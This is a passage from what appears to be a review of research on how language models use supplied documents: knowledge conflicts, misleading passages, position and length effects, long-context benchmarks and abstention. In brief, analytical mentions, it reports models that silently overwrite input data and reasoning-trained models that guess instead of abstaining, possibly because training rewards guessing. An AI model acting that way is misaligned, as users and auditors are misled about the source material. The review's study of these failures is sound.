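In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to copying. They gave nine open-weight models small sets of facts in the form "subject, relation, object" and asked for a sentence or two expressing them. The facts were about Czech and Slovak subjects and came in three versions: true, altered with other real names and dates, and altered with invented ones. The models wrote in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers. An LLM judge scored the faithfulness of each text from 1 to 5.

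With Kimi K3 as the judge, texts based on the swapped facts scored on average only 0.049 points lower than texts based on the true ones, and texts based on the invented facts scored 0.030 lower. These averages can hide rare but serious errors. If every overwritten fact lowered a text's score by the full four points, a drop of 0.049 would amount to about one text in 80. In one clear case, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the true date. In another, it refused to accept 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born.

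The choice of judge affected the results more than the alteration did. On the same texts, DeepSeek V4 Pro put the drop for swapped facts at 0.177, more than three times Kimi's figure. Kochelka and colleagues trust Kimi more because it agreed better with human annotators. On texts set aside for checking, its kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more, was 0.711, against 0.350 for DeepSeek. But Kimi also scored texts higher than the annotators did, by 0.35 points for true facts and 0.16 for swapped ones. That difference of 0.19 is nearly four times the drop Kimi measured, so the real drop could be zero.

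The small effect doesn't show that models handle conflicts well in general, because the data may often not have conflicted with anything the model had learned. When asked whether a set of facts was true, swapped or invented, the smallest models did no better than chance and the best model was right only 54% of the time. An instruction to treat the data as authoritative changed the average score by just 0.012. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a contradiction rarely interferes when a task needs little more than restating the input.

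### False passages and passages about the wrong year

A true document can also mislead. A model asked about California's minimum wage in 2015 may use the figure from a passage about 2016. Wang and colleagues built 959 multiple-choice questions to compare such passages with false ones. Each question has three passages. The first is correct, the second is true but about the wrong year, place or person, and the third falsely gives the second's answer for the right year, place or person. The second and third therefore support the same wrong answer. One of the five options is always "Insufficient information".

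The experiment used six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and only questions that each model answered correctly with no passage. The false passage alone led the models to the wrong answer 75.4% of the time. The true but inapplicable passage did so 29.3% of the time, although OLMo-2-13B raised that average with a rate of 73%.

Some of those initially correct answers must have been lucky guesses. When Wang and colleagues took 200 of the questions and required the model to answer correctly with the options in three different orders, the rate for false passages fell from 71% to 58%, averaged over the three orders. As in Jeripity Venkata's multi-turn test, models gave way less often when they knew the answer reliably.

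Adding the correct passage reduced errors from the inapplicable one to 0.9%. With the false passage, the models still chose the wrong answer 21% of the time. This rate was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did. The effect of order could matter for products that list search results by rank, where a false page at the top may outweigh a correct one below it.

Wang and colleagues then told the models to answer only from passages that applied to the question, not to correct those passages with outside knowledge, and to decline if such passages were missing or in conflict. A model given only a false passage follows this instruction by giving the false answer, since the passage applies to the question. The table shows how often the models followed the instruction.

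| Passages supplied | Response called for | Before the instruction | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | The false answer | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| True but inapplicable | Decline | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct | The correct answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Correct and inapplicable | The correct answer | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Correct and false | Decline | 1.7% | 44.5% |

The instruction mainly made the models decline more. That was right for the inapplicable passage, where the share of wrong answers halved to 15.1%, but accuracy also fell by about 7 points when the models had a good passage. The models followed false passages slightly less often than before. They picked an option without any written reasoning, so larger models or ones in a reasoning mode may do better.

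Many of the errors come from failing to identify that a passage doesn't apply. When asked directly, the models identified only 62% of the inapplicable passages, even though each one stated its year, place or subject. On questions where a model did identify the mismatch when asked, it still chose the wrong answer 20% of the time.

### Conflict in long inputs

Two studies test such conflicts at different input lengths. In one, Fu and colleagues built 300 questions for each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using only questions that the model consistently answered the same way. They gave the model a passage that either agreed with that answer or contradicted it, surrounded by increasing amounts of irrelevant text. Both models did better with the agreeing passage, and the gap grew with length, reaching 10 points for Llama. The share of responses that gave the learned answer despite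 a contradicting passage also grew with length.

Fu and colleagues conclude that models rely more on parametric knowledge as the input gets longer. The models' answers do match that knowledge more often, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives the passage less weight after reading it. A model might fail to find the passage among the filler and answer from memory. It would then be right when the passage agreed with its training and wrong when it didn't, so the accuracy gap between the two cases would widen in the same way.

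Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used much longer inputs and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They hid two sentences in 10,000 to 1 million characters of book text, or very roughly 2,000 to 240,000 tokens. One sentence might say that a character is vegan, and the other that falafel contains minced lamb. A model that relies on the text should conclude that this character can't eat falafel. In the comparison condition, the second sentence was true, for example that brandade is made with salted cod. The prompt told the models to use only the context and cite the lines they relied on.

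Average accuracy across the models fell from 76.2% with the true sentence to 69.2% with the false one. The share of responses with both a correct answer and correct citations fell from 49.9% to 44.0%. Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B lost 17 or 20, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

Those losses probably overstate how often the models rejected the false sentence. A model that misses the line about brandade can still answer correctly if it already knows that brandade contains fish, but a model that misses the false line about falafel has no other way to get the expected answer. The results also don't establish that conflict does more harm in longer inputs. Accuracy fell with length in both conditions and stayed lower with the false sentence, which would also happen if the conflict lowered accuracy by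 the same amount at every length. The two studies show that conflicts remain a problem in long inputs, but they can't distinguish between models distrusting a passage and failing to find it.

### When a model should override its context

Researchers disagree about whether a model has failed when it answers from a true memory instead of a false document. Longpre and colleagues hold that it has, partly because an answer from outside the retrieved text is harder to interpret. Facts also change after a model's training ends. If a new filing names a new chief executive, a model that gives the old name is wrong, and it may be unable to distinguish this case from one where the filing contains a mistake.

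Strict agreement also matters to anyone checking records for errors. When Llama 4 Scout changed 2013 to 1620, it made the sentence true but hid an error in the data that an auditor would have needed to see.

Wang and colleagues argue instead that following the context is useful only if the context is true and applies to the question, because otherwise a faithful model gives a wrong answer. Jeripity Venkata adds that a model that follows almost any document is easy to correct but also easy to deceive. One of the absurd passages that Sun and colleagues used recommends motor oil for toothache, which would be dangerous for a health service to repeat.

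Sun and colleagues think the task determines whether a model should rely on its context or its parametric knowledge. They warn that pushing models to always follow the context could make them more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a document to manipulate the model. They also found that parametric knowledge can bias LLM judges, which sometimes reject an answer that agrees with the reference they were given.

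Both sides should agree that a model should follow the document when the document is right and the user is wrong. Perez tested this by giving models data that showed no supermarket within walking distance of a point in Chicago, then asking a question that assumed supermarkets were easy to reach. Whether a model rejected the false premise depended more on its family and generation than on its size.

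The case for letting a model quietly choose between its sources depends on it choosing well, and the evidence so far is discouraging. GPT-5.2 resisted absurd passages much better than plausible ones, and human readers are also likely to miss plausible errors. The models tested by Wang and colleagues failed to identify more than a third of the passages that didn't apply.

For oversight, it would usually be safer for the model to report what the document contains and separately flag any disagreement with what it has learned, so that the reader can decide which source to trust. Models don't yet do this reliably. Sun and colleagues gave models two passages with different answers and expected them to present both. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 out of 100 when one passage was absurd and 59.7 when both were plausible.

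## Experiments that move a fact or lengthen the input

Some experiments give a model a fact or question that involves no knowledge conflict, then change its position in the input or the amount of text around it. They can show whether the model fails to find or use a passage in a long text.

### Position and length

Suppose a council keeps 300 bridge inspection records, and someone asks a model for the load limit of the Mill Lane bridge. To measure the effect of position, an experimenter puts all 300 records in the prompt, with the Mill Lane record first, 150th or last. The text is otherwise identical, so any change in accuracy comes from the move. To measure the effect of length, the experimenter keeps the Mill Lane record last and puts 10, 100 or 299 other records before it.

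Tests that use real long documents usually vary the fact's position and the input's length together. The answer is wherever the writer put it, and in a longer document it tends to be further from either end and among more passages that resemble it. The questions may also be harder, as they may have been in Roig's longer document sets. If a model gets 85% on short reports and 70% on long ones, the scores alone don't show which of these differences contributed to the drop.

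Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Zhang, Peng and colleagues who designed the paired questions described earlier, checked 11 well-known long-context tests for this problem in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. Six of the tests, including the widely used LongBench and SCROLLS, don't control where the relevant material appears. The tests that do control it mostly involve finding something in the text, and none of the 11 varies position, length and the type of surrounding text together on tasks that require reasoning.

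Even a careful experiment can't separate position from length completely, because a record at the same relative position in a longer prompt is farther from a question that comes last. For a record halfway through the prompt, that distance grows from about 4,000 tokens in an 8K prompt to about 32,000 in a 64K prompt.

### From a planted sentence to harder searches

Research on position effects goes back to Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position. The models were most accurate when it was near the beginning or the end and least accurate when it was in the middle, so the graph of accuracy against position is U-shaped. Researchers still call this the lost-in-the-middle effect.

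In the same year, Greg Kamradt published the Needle in a Haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long text and checks whether a model can retrieve it. Varying the sentence's position and the text's length shows where the model starts to miss it. The hidden sentence usually has nothing to do with the surrounding text and shares words with the question, which makes it easier to find.

Later tests made the search harder. RULER (2024) adds tasks where the model must follow a chain of variables or combine items from across the text. NoLiMa (2025) removes most of the wording that the question shares with the relevant sentence. A question in that style might ask who has been to Berlin when the text says only that somebody lives beside the Brandenburg Gate, so the model can't find the sentence by matching words. Chroma, a company that makes databases for retrieval, used the phrase "context rot"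 in a 2025 report on how retrieval gets worse in long inputs.

None of these tests shows whether a model that finds the right passage in a long prompt will use it as well as it would in a short one. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du and colleagues (2025) concluded that it will not. Newer experiments support that conclusion for some models and some kinds of surrounding text.

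### The Context Rot Evaluation

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested position on a reasoning task. They took school maths problems from a collection called GSM8K and hid each one in filler, either at the end of the prompt or in the middle. The prompts were 8K, 32K or 64K long. The filler was one of three kinds:

- other maths problems with worked solutions
- other maths problems without solutions
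- unrelated prose from Wikipedia and news sites

So the experiment moves the whole question, whereas Liu and colleagues moved only the evidence. Nine models from Chinese developers each answered 50 problems per condition. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the problem moved from the end to the middle. A minus sign marks a gain.

| Model | Solved problems, 8K | 32K | 64K | Unsolved problems, 8K | 32K | 64K |
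|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86 | 84 | 94 | about 54 | 90 | 88 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 12 | 24 | 88 | 76 | 20 | 94 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 12 | 20 | 34 | 26 | 30 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 22 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −4 | 0 | 6 | 54 | 42 | 36 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | 8 | 16 | 32 | 56 | 44 | 54 |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | 0 | −2 | −2 | 36 | 40 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 18 |
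| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | −2 | 2 | −2 | 20 | 38 | 34 |

When the filler was solved problems, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash correctly answered 96% of problems placed at the end of a 64K prompt and 8% of those placed in the middle. It scored 12% in the middle on a second sample of problems, so the drop wasn't peculiar to the first 50. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model, fell from 94% to zero. DeepSeek-V3.2's score didn't drop at any length. Many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, because a score near 50% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. Only six of the 27 drops with solved problems passed the study's strict significance test: all three of Qwen's, and those of both MiMo models and GLM-4.7-FlashX at 64K.

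The newer releases did better with solved problems, but most of that improvement came from MiMo, whose drop at 64K shrank from 88 points to 32. The earlier DeepSeek and Kimi models had little room to improve. With unsolved problems, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points, and at 8K DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost more than its predecessor had. Reasoning mode didn't seem to protect them, as there was no clear difference in losses between the three models that ran with it on and GLM-5.1, which ran with it off.

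Zhang and colleagues conclude that these failures get worse as the context gets longer. That holds for the vulnerable models when the filler is solved problems, but it doesn't fit the results with unsolved problems well. With those, Kimi k2.5's loss shrank from 54 points at 8K to 36 at 64K, and MiMo-v2-Flash's fell from 76 points to 20 and then rose to 94. Zhang and colleagues mention DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an exception, but these two models are exceptions too.

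When the filler was ordinary prose, being in the middle did little harm to most of the models tested. MiMo-v2-Flash, which lost 88 points at 64K when the filler was solved problems, gained 2 points when it was encyclopedia and news text. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi k2.5 stayed within 4 points at every length. Qwen was the exception, losing about 30 points at both 32K and 64K. GLM-4.7-FlashX lost 14 points at 64K, which could be chance. The study gives results with prose filler only for the five older models.

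### Answers to the neighbouring question

The wrong answers suggest that the models sometimes solved a filler problem instead of the intended one. For the five older models, 76% of the errors in the middle position matched the correct answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% of the errors at the end. But a random wrong number will often match one of these answers by coincidence, because most of them are small whole numbers and a long prompt contains many filler problems.

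Counting only the errors that match the last filler problem in the prompt gives a result that is harder to explain away. With solved problems as filler at 8K, all of Qwen's errors in the middle position were the answer to the last filler problem, but none of its errors at the end position were. Qwen was apparently repeating the solution nearest to where it started writing. With unsolved problems as filler, the errors of Qwen and MiMo-v2-Flash still often matched some filler problem but rarely the last one, so the models weren't simply answering whatever came last.

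Zhang and colleagues then added copies of the target problem. The table shows each model's results with the filler that hurt its performance most at 8K, which was solved problems for Qwen and unsolved problems for the other models.

| Model | End only | Middle only | Twice in the middle | Middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 90% | 4% | 4% | 94% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 98% | 22% | 70% | 98% |
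| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90% | 64% | 74% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 94% | 40% | 92% | 96% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |

A copy at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal score, so the filler hadn't stopped them from doing the maths. At 64K, the study tried this on the four older models that had lost accuracy among solved problems. MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 recovered fully. Qwen rose from 0% to 84% and GLM-4.7-FlashX from 56% to 78%, still 10 and 12 points below their scores at the end. With 50 problems per condition, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance, though the study treats both results as partial recoveries.

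Putting two copies of the problem in the middle raised Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92%, even though the problem was no closer to the end. One explanation is that a repeated problem stands out from its neighbours, which would mean that Kimi had trouble telling which problem to solve. Qwen improved only when a copy was placed at the end, so its failure looks more like an effect of position.

A second set of tests also points towards confusion between tasks. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment at 8K with multiple-choice science questions. When the target question was placed among solved questions, all nine models did worse with it in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, though only Qwen's drop was statistically significant. Among unsolved questions, the three models tested did much worse even with the target question at the end. MiMo-v2-Flash, for example, got 100% with no filler and 54% with it.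 Position can't explain that loss, because the end is the most favourable position. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results with unsolved questions may reflect interference from similar text as much as position.

The experiment also does not test the U-shaped curve, because it never puts the problem at the beginning. "Middle" here could mean anywhere other than the end.

Somebody who asks one question about one long report can avoid most of this problem by putting the question last. The results matter more for prompts that contain many similar tasks, such as a batch of exam answers to grade, or for an instruction deep in an email thread. In those cases, a model may answer the wrong question correctly.

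### Cutting the text down

A simple way to test the effect of prompt length is to shorten a long prompt and see whether the score changes. Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, shows that this test easily goes wrong because many experiments cut text out of the middle without checking what it contains, and so often remove the evidence along with the padding. The score then falls because the prompt no longer contains the information needed to answer.

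Arjmandi ran the same questions with two kinds of cut, one that removed the middle of the prompt regardless of what it contained, and one that first identified the text needed for the answer and cut only from the rest. One of the tests was BABILong, in which simple facts such as "Mary went to the garden" are scattered through the text of old books and the questions are about where a person or an object is. The table shows the scores on 240 questions with the full prompt and with the prompt cut to a quarter of its length.

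| Model | Full prompt | Middle removed | Only filler removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 16% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 28% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 31% | 95% |

After the blind cut, fewer than 1% of the prompts still had all their facts, so the results in that column don't show that models need long contexts. Removing only the filler raised the two smaller models' scores by 8 and 10 points, both statistically significant, and made no clear difference to the larger two.

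Arjmandi describes Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as already at their ceiling with the full prompt, which is fair for GPT-5.5. But Opus 4.7 still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong after most of the filler was removed, so something other than the filler must have caused most of its errors. The scoring method may be partly responsible, since it requires an exact match with the first line of the response and would count a correct but wordy answer as wrong. That could also explain why Haiku scored only 20% on such simple questions.

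These results limit the claim that length alone hurts performance, but they don't refute it. The longest BABILong prompts in the experiment were 32K, and a quarter of the questions had no filler, which dilutes any benefit from removing it. The results do suggest that irrelevant prose does little harm to a strong recent model at lengths up to 32K. The Context Rot Evaluation found much the same with its neutral filler.

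### Frontier models at a million tokens

The developers of the leading models publish results at far greater lengths, mostly from two tests that OpenAI released.

MRCR (Multi-Round Coreference Resolution) uses a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times. In the eight-needle version, the user might ask for a poem about herons eight times, among many other requests, and get eight different poems. At the end, the user asks the model to reproduce one of them, such as the third. The model must find the eight near-identical exchanges and tell them apart by their order. A program scores the response by how closely its text matches the original.

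OpenAI published these scores for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, alongside those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Length of conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256K to 512K | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512K to 1M | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Sol lost nearly 18 points between the two length ranges, while Astra lost fewer than 4. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing." That seems right for finding and reproducing a specified passage. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, longer than almost any single document people would ask a model to read.

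The 96.3% is an average of similarity scores, so it could mean that nearly 4% of the responses were entirely wrong or that about twice as many were half right. It is also the best result at any reasoning effort, so customers who use a cheaper setting may get worse results. OpenAI's table gives no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini models, so readers can't use it to compare the companies on this test.

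GraphWalks requires more than retrieval. The prompt is a very long list of one-way links between points, whose names are meaningless strings of letters and digits. In the "parents" task, the model must list every point that links directly to a given one. In the breadth-first search task, it must list every point it can reach from a starting point in a certain number of steps. If it misses a link early in the search, it can also miss all the points reached through that link.

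The score, F1, penalises both missing and surplus items:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of listed points that are correct and R is the share of correct points that the model listed. If there are ten correct points and the model lists eight of them and nothing else, P is 1, R is 0.8 and F1 is about 0.89. Anthropic published the following scores, out of 100, in June 2026.

| Task and length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
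|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256K | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1M | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Search, 256K | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Search, 1M | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

Mythos 5 was almost perfect on the parents task at 256K. It missed one point in four of its five runs, in the same problem each time, and none in the fifth. At 1M it lost only 2.5 points on this task but nearly 12 on the search task, which suggests that length hurts combining many links more than finding them. But the longer prompts probably also contain larger graphs, which may make the search itself harder, so length may not be the only cause.

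The GPT-5.5 column isn't a fair comparison with the others because those scores come from OpenAI, while Anthropic changed the test for its own models. Anthropic reworded an ambiguous instruction about the number of steps. It also gave full marks for an empty answer when no point qualified, which the published scoring counts as zero. The original scoring may also have affected Arjmandi's results on the search task, where Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 all scored close to 70% with or without the irrelevant links. A limit of the test may explain why three different models scored about the same.

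The GraphWalks scores are also older than the MRCR ones, and Anthropic didn't update them in its next two major releases. The long-context sections of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, each have only one test, ProgramBench. It gives a model a finished program and its documentation and asks it to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks. Anthropic argues that the test is close to practical work and uses contexts of up to a million tokens.

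That is a reasonable argument for judging a coding assistant, but one pass rate for the whole task doesn't show whether the model did worse as its context filled up. A model working this way can also rerun the program whenever it loses track of a detail, but someone relying on a single reading of a case file can't count on a similar check.

Other developers have made similar choices. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context tests in the official materials for the four newer models in their study. None appeared in the main results tables, although each developer reported several coding or agent tests there. A buyer who wants to know how such a model handles the middle of a long record will probably have to test it.

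### Finding, counting and noticing

Retrieval tests tell the model what to look for, but in a counting task every item matters. Oolong, another test in Arjmandi's study, gives models a long list of labelled items and asks which label is the most or least common. Arjmandi cut the lists to a quarter of their length and recalculated the correct answers. This didn't make the task noticeably easier for the three Claude models, whose scores changed by less than 6 points in either direction, with no statistically significant changes. The test is lenient, since a model can often name the most common label from a rough impression, whereas an auditor may need to know that exactly 17 of the 300 bridges are overdue for inspection.

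Removing irrelevant text doesn't always improve retrieval. When Arjmandi removed unrelated exchanges from MRCR conversations but kept all the repeated requests, Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower, a significant drop whose cause is unclear.

None of these tests measures whether a model reports something that nobody asked about. A model with perfect retrieval would give the Mill Lane load limit from any of the 300 positions, but it might still leave out the cracked bolts when asked to summarise the records for the council. To test that, an experimenter would have to give the model a general task, plant a fact that a careful reader would report, and vary its position in the file in the same way. Such omissions don't require a very long input. The consultations behind the incomplete notes that Asgari and colleagues checked averaged only about 110 sentences.

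## Comparisons of models of different sizes

The evidence so far is mixed on whether larger versions of a model, which cost more to run, make fewer errors when reading documents. Llama 3.1 70B fabricated more often than the 8B version in Roig's experiment but less often on FaithEval.

### Comparing within a family

Ranking models from different developers can't show much about the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training text, design and post-training (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Comparing models of different sizes within one family removes many of those differences.

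Zhang and colleagues published PFaithBench, the paired-question test described in the first section, in October 2026. Its main score, strict accuracy, requires the right response to both versions of a question. The five Llama models, with a mean size of 30 billion parameters, averaged 33%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with a mean size under 9 billion, averaged 45% with reasoning off. Zhang and colleagues conclude from such averages that strict accuracy has no clear positive relationship with model size.

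Within model families, strict accuracy mostly increased with size. It rose from 33% for Llama 3.1 8B to 50% for the 70B version, from 28% for the smallest Gemma 2 model to 49% for the largest, and from 35% to 54% across the five Qwen3.5 sizes. The Llama average is low partly because it includes a 1B model that scored 6%.

Models in the same family can differ in more than size. According to Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), every Qwen3 model was trained on about 36 trillion tokens of text in the same three stages, but post-training differed. The 32B version went through several stages that included reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good answers. The versions from 0.6B to 14B learned to imitate larger models, a method called distillation that takes less compute. A difference between the 14B and 32B models could therefore come from post-training.

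The context used in training can also change how much a model later relies on documents, so two models of the same size could differ for this reason alone. *Information Abundance Paradox* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with more relevant context improved performance when the test context was helpful, but made models less robust when it was missing or misleading.

### The Qwen3 models on paired questions

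PFaithBench has 3,344 questions in four sets. One set requires facts from several passages, and another uses a single passage. The other two use passages that are either true or altered to state something false. The prompt tells models to use only the passages and to answer "I don't know" if they aren't sufficient. One question is when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. Its sufficient passage gives the state and the year, 1852, while its insufficient passage mentions compulsory education without either.

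Zhang and colleagues tested 27 models but report 39, because they count 12 of them twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. By the published averages, 34 of the 39 over-answered more often than they over-abstained. The table shows the Qwen3 models with reasoning off.

| Qwen3 version | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Correct with a sufficient passage | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
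| 0.6B | 48% | 11% | 55% | 27% |
| 1.7B | 48% | 11% | 53% | 26% |
| 4B | 27% | 19% | 63% | 45% |
| 8B | 18% | 27% | 64% | 51% |
| 14B | 26% | 12% | 75% | 55% |
| 32B | 34% | 8% | 78% | 52% |

Over-answering fell as model size increased to 8B and then rose, but this measure alone doesn't show how size affects performance. The 8B model also declined more than a quarter of the questions it could have answered, the highest rate of the six models. The share of correct answers kept rising to 32B, and strict accuracy peaked at 14B.

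A simple calculation helps to separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability to recognise a sufficient passage. Take the share of questions it answers with the sufficient passage and subtract the share it answers with the insufficient one:

D = (1 − over-abstention) − over-answering.

A model that ignored the passages and answered a fixed share of questions at random would have a D of zero, however large that share was. D is 41 points for the two smallest models, 54 for 4B, 55 for 8B, 61 for 14B and 58 for 32B. The larger models were therefore better at distinguishing questions they had enough information to answer, at least up to 14B. Over-answering rose after 8B mostly because the models became more likely to answer any question.

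Qwen3 32B rewrote the passages for three of the four sets, so it was partly tested on its own writing. That can't explain the whole rise, because the 32B model over-answered 41% of the time and the 8B model 23% in the remaining set, where Zhang and colleagues swapped out a whole passage instead.

Zhang and colleagues also take the low strict scores as evidence that a model can be good at answering and good at declining without switching between them properly. For the Qwen3 models, the low scores mostly follow from multiplying the two success rates. The 32B model answered 78% of the questions correctly with sufficient passages and declined 66% with insufficient ones. If the two outcomes were independent, it would do both on 52% of the questions, which matches its strict score.

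Models of every size were less accurate when the passage had been altered to be false. Between 0.6B and 32B, accuracy with true passages rose from 80% to 90%, but accuracy with false ones rose only from 44% to 48%. None of the 39 entries got above 54% with false passages. The 8B model often responded to a knowledge conflict by declining to answer. When the passage was sufficient to answer the question, it declined 14% of the time if the passage was true and 46% if it was false. Jeripity Venkata's models did far better when told to use only the document, but that document was one sentence long.

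### Reasoning mode

A Qwen model uses the same parameters whether reasoning is on or off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that in Qwen3, the software turns reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of the response, which the model has been trained to follow with a direct answer. Comparing the two modes therefore avoids the training differences that complicate comparisons between models of different sizes.

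| Model | Over-answering, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Strict accuracy, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48% | 84% | 27% | 11% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 85% | 26% | 11% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 42% | 45% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 18% | 41% | 51% | 45% |
| Qwen3 14B | 26% | 49% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% | 56% | 52% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 35% | 62% | 35% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 43% | 42% | 38% | 43% |
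| Qwen3.5 4B | 35% | 58% | 48% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30% | 54% | 54% | 35% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28% | 57% | 55% | 34% |

Turning reasoning on made 10 of the 12 models over-answer more and over-abstain less. The larger models became not only more willing to answer but also worse at distinguishing sufficient passages from insufficient ones, with Qwen3 32B's value of D falling from 58 to 40 points. Reasoning also reversed the size trend, so that strict accuracy fell steadily from 8B to 32B.

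Qwen3.5 9B is the clear exception, because reasoning cut its over-answering from 32% to 17%. Its strict accuracy of 64% was also the highest in the study. Reasoning increased over-answering in the 4B and 27B models from the same release, so neither its size nor its release explains the result.

Even with reasoning off, these models wrote some reasoning, because the prompt asked every model to reason step by step before answering, inside the same kind of marked block that Qwen's reasoning mode uses. The experiment therefore compares a short explanation with longer built-in reasoning, and the overlap in format may have affected some responses.

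The 12 models all come from Alibaba, but there is similar evidence from elsewhere. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its weight and the question doesn't state it. Versions of two ordinary models with further training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average. Allowing more reasoning generally made abstention worse. Models sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Many of these questions involve no document, but *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) reports that reasoning models made less use of supplied context than other models.

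Zhang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers encourages models to guess. If a correct answer earns a reward and "I don't know" counts as wrong, a model never scores worse by guessing than by abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this in Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. The stage that used such rewards reduced abstention. Turning on reasoning to make a checker more careful could therefore produce more invented answers.

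### How training compares with size

Zhang and colleagues also trained small models to switch between answering and declining. They used reinforcement learning on balanced pairs of sufficient and insufficient passages, rewarding "I don't know" when it was the right response. Llama 3.1 8B's over-answering fell from 49% to 14%, while its over-abstention rose only from 9% to 12%. Its strict accuracy rose from 33% to 64%, well above the 50% that the 70B model scored without this training. Qwen3 4B reached 62%, higher than any Qwen3 model that had not been trained this way.

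The researchers built the training examples in the same way as the test, which probably raised the scores. But scores also improved on the two sets of questions they kept out of training. These results limit what we can conclude from Joren and colleagues' failure to teach Mistral 7B to decline. That study used a different training method and less balanced examples.

The choice of examples strongly affected the results. In one version, all the sufficient examples came from questions with several passages, and all the insufficient ones came from questions with a single passage. Llama 3.1 8B apparently learned to recognise the source. It over-answered 63% of the multi-passage questions and declined 62% of the single-passage questions even when the passage was sufficient.

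Size can still help after such training. In *RSAT*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells that supported each step. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the cited cells support the reasoning. After training, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.48, 0.74 and 0.97, and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion scored 0.85, 0.95 and 0.98. Before training, all six scored below 0.09 with no clear trend by size, largely because they often failed to produce the required format. The trained scores may be inflated, since the same automatic scorer supplied both the training reward and the final grade.

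### Knowledge that grows with size

Larger models store more facts that they can substitute for a document's contents. On PFaithBench, leakage (correct answers when the passage was insufficient) became more common with size in most model families. This doesn't prove that larger models are more prone to ignore the instruction to use only the passage, because a model can leak only answers it has learned.

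Some leaks are reasonable inferences. One passage about the singer Camila Cabello no longer gave her native language but still mentioned that she was born in Havana. Llama 3.3 70B inferred that her native language was Spanish, which the test counts as a failure.

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied two older families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, which had no post-training to complicate the comparison. They placed a sentence or a single word before an unfinished statement and measured the change in a model's raw score, or logit, for a word w:

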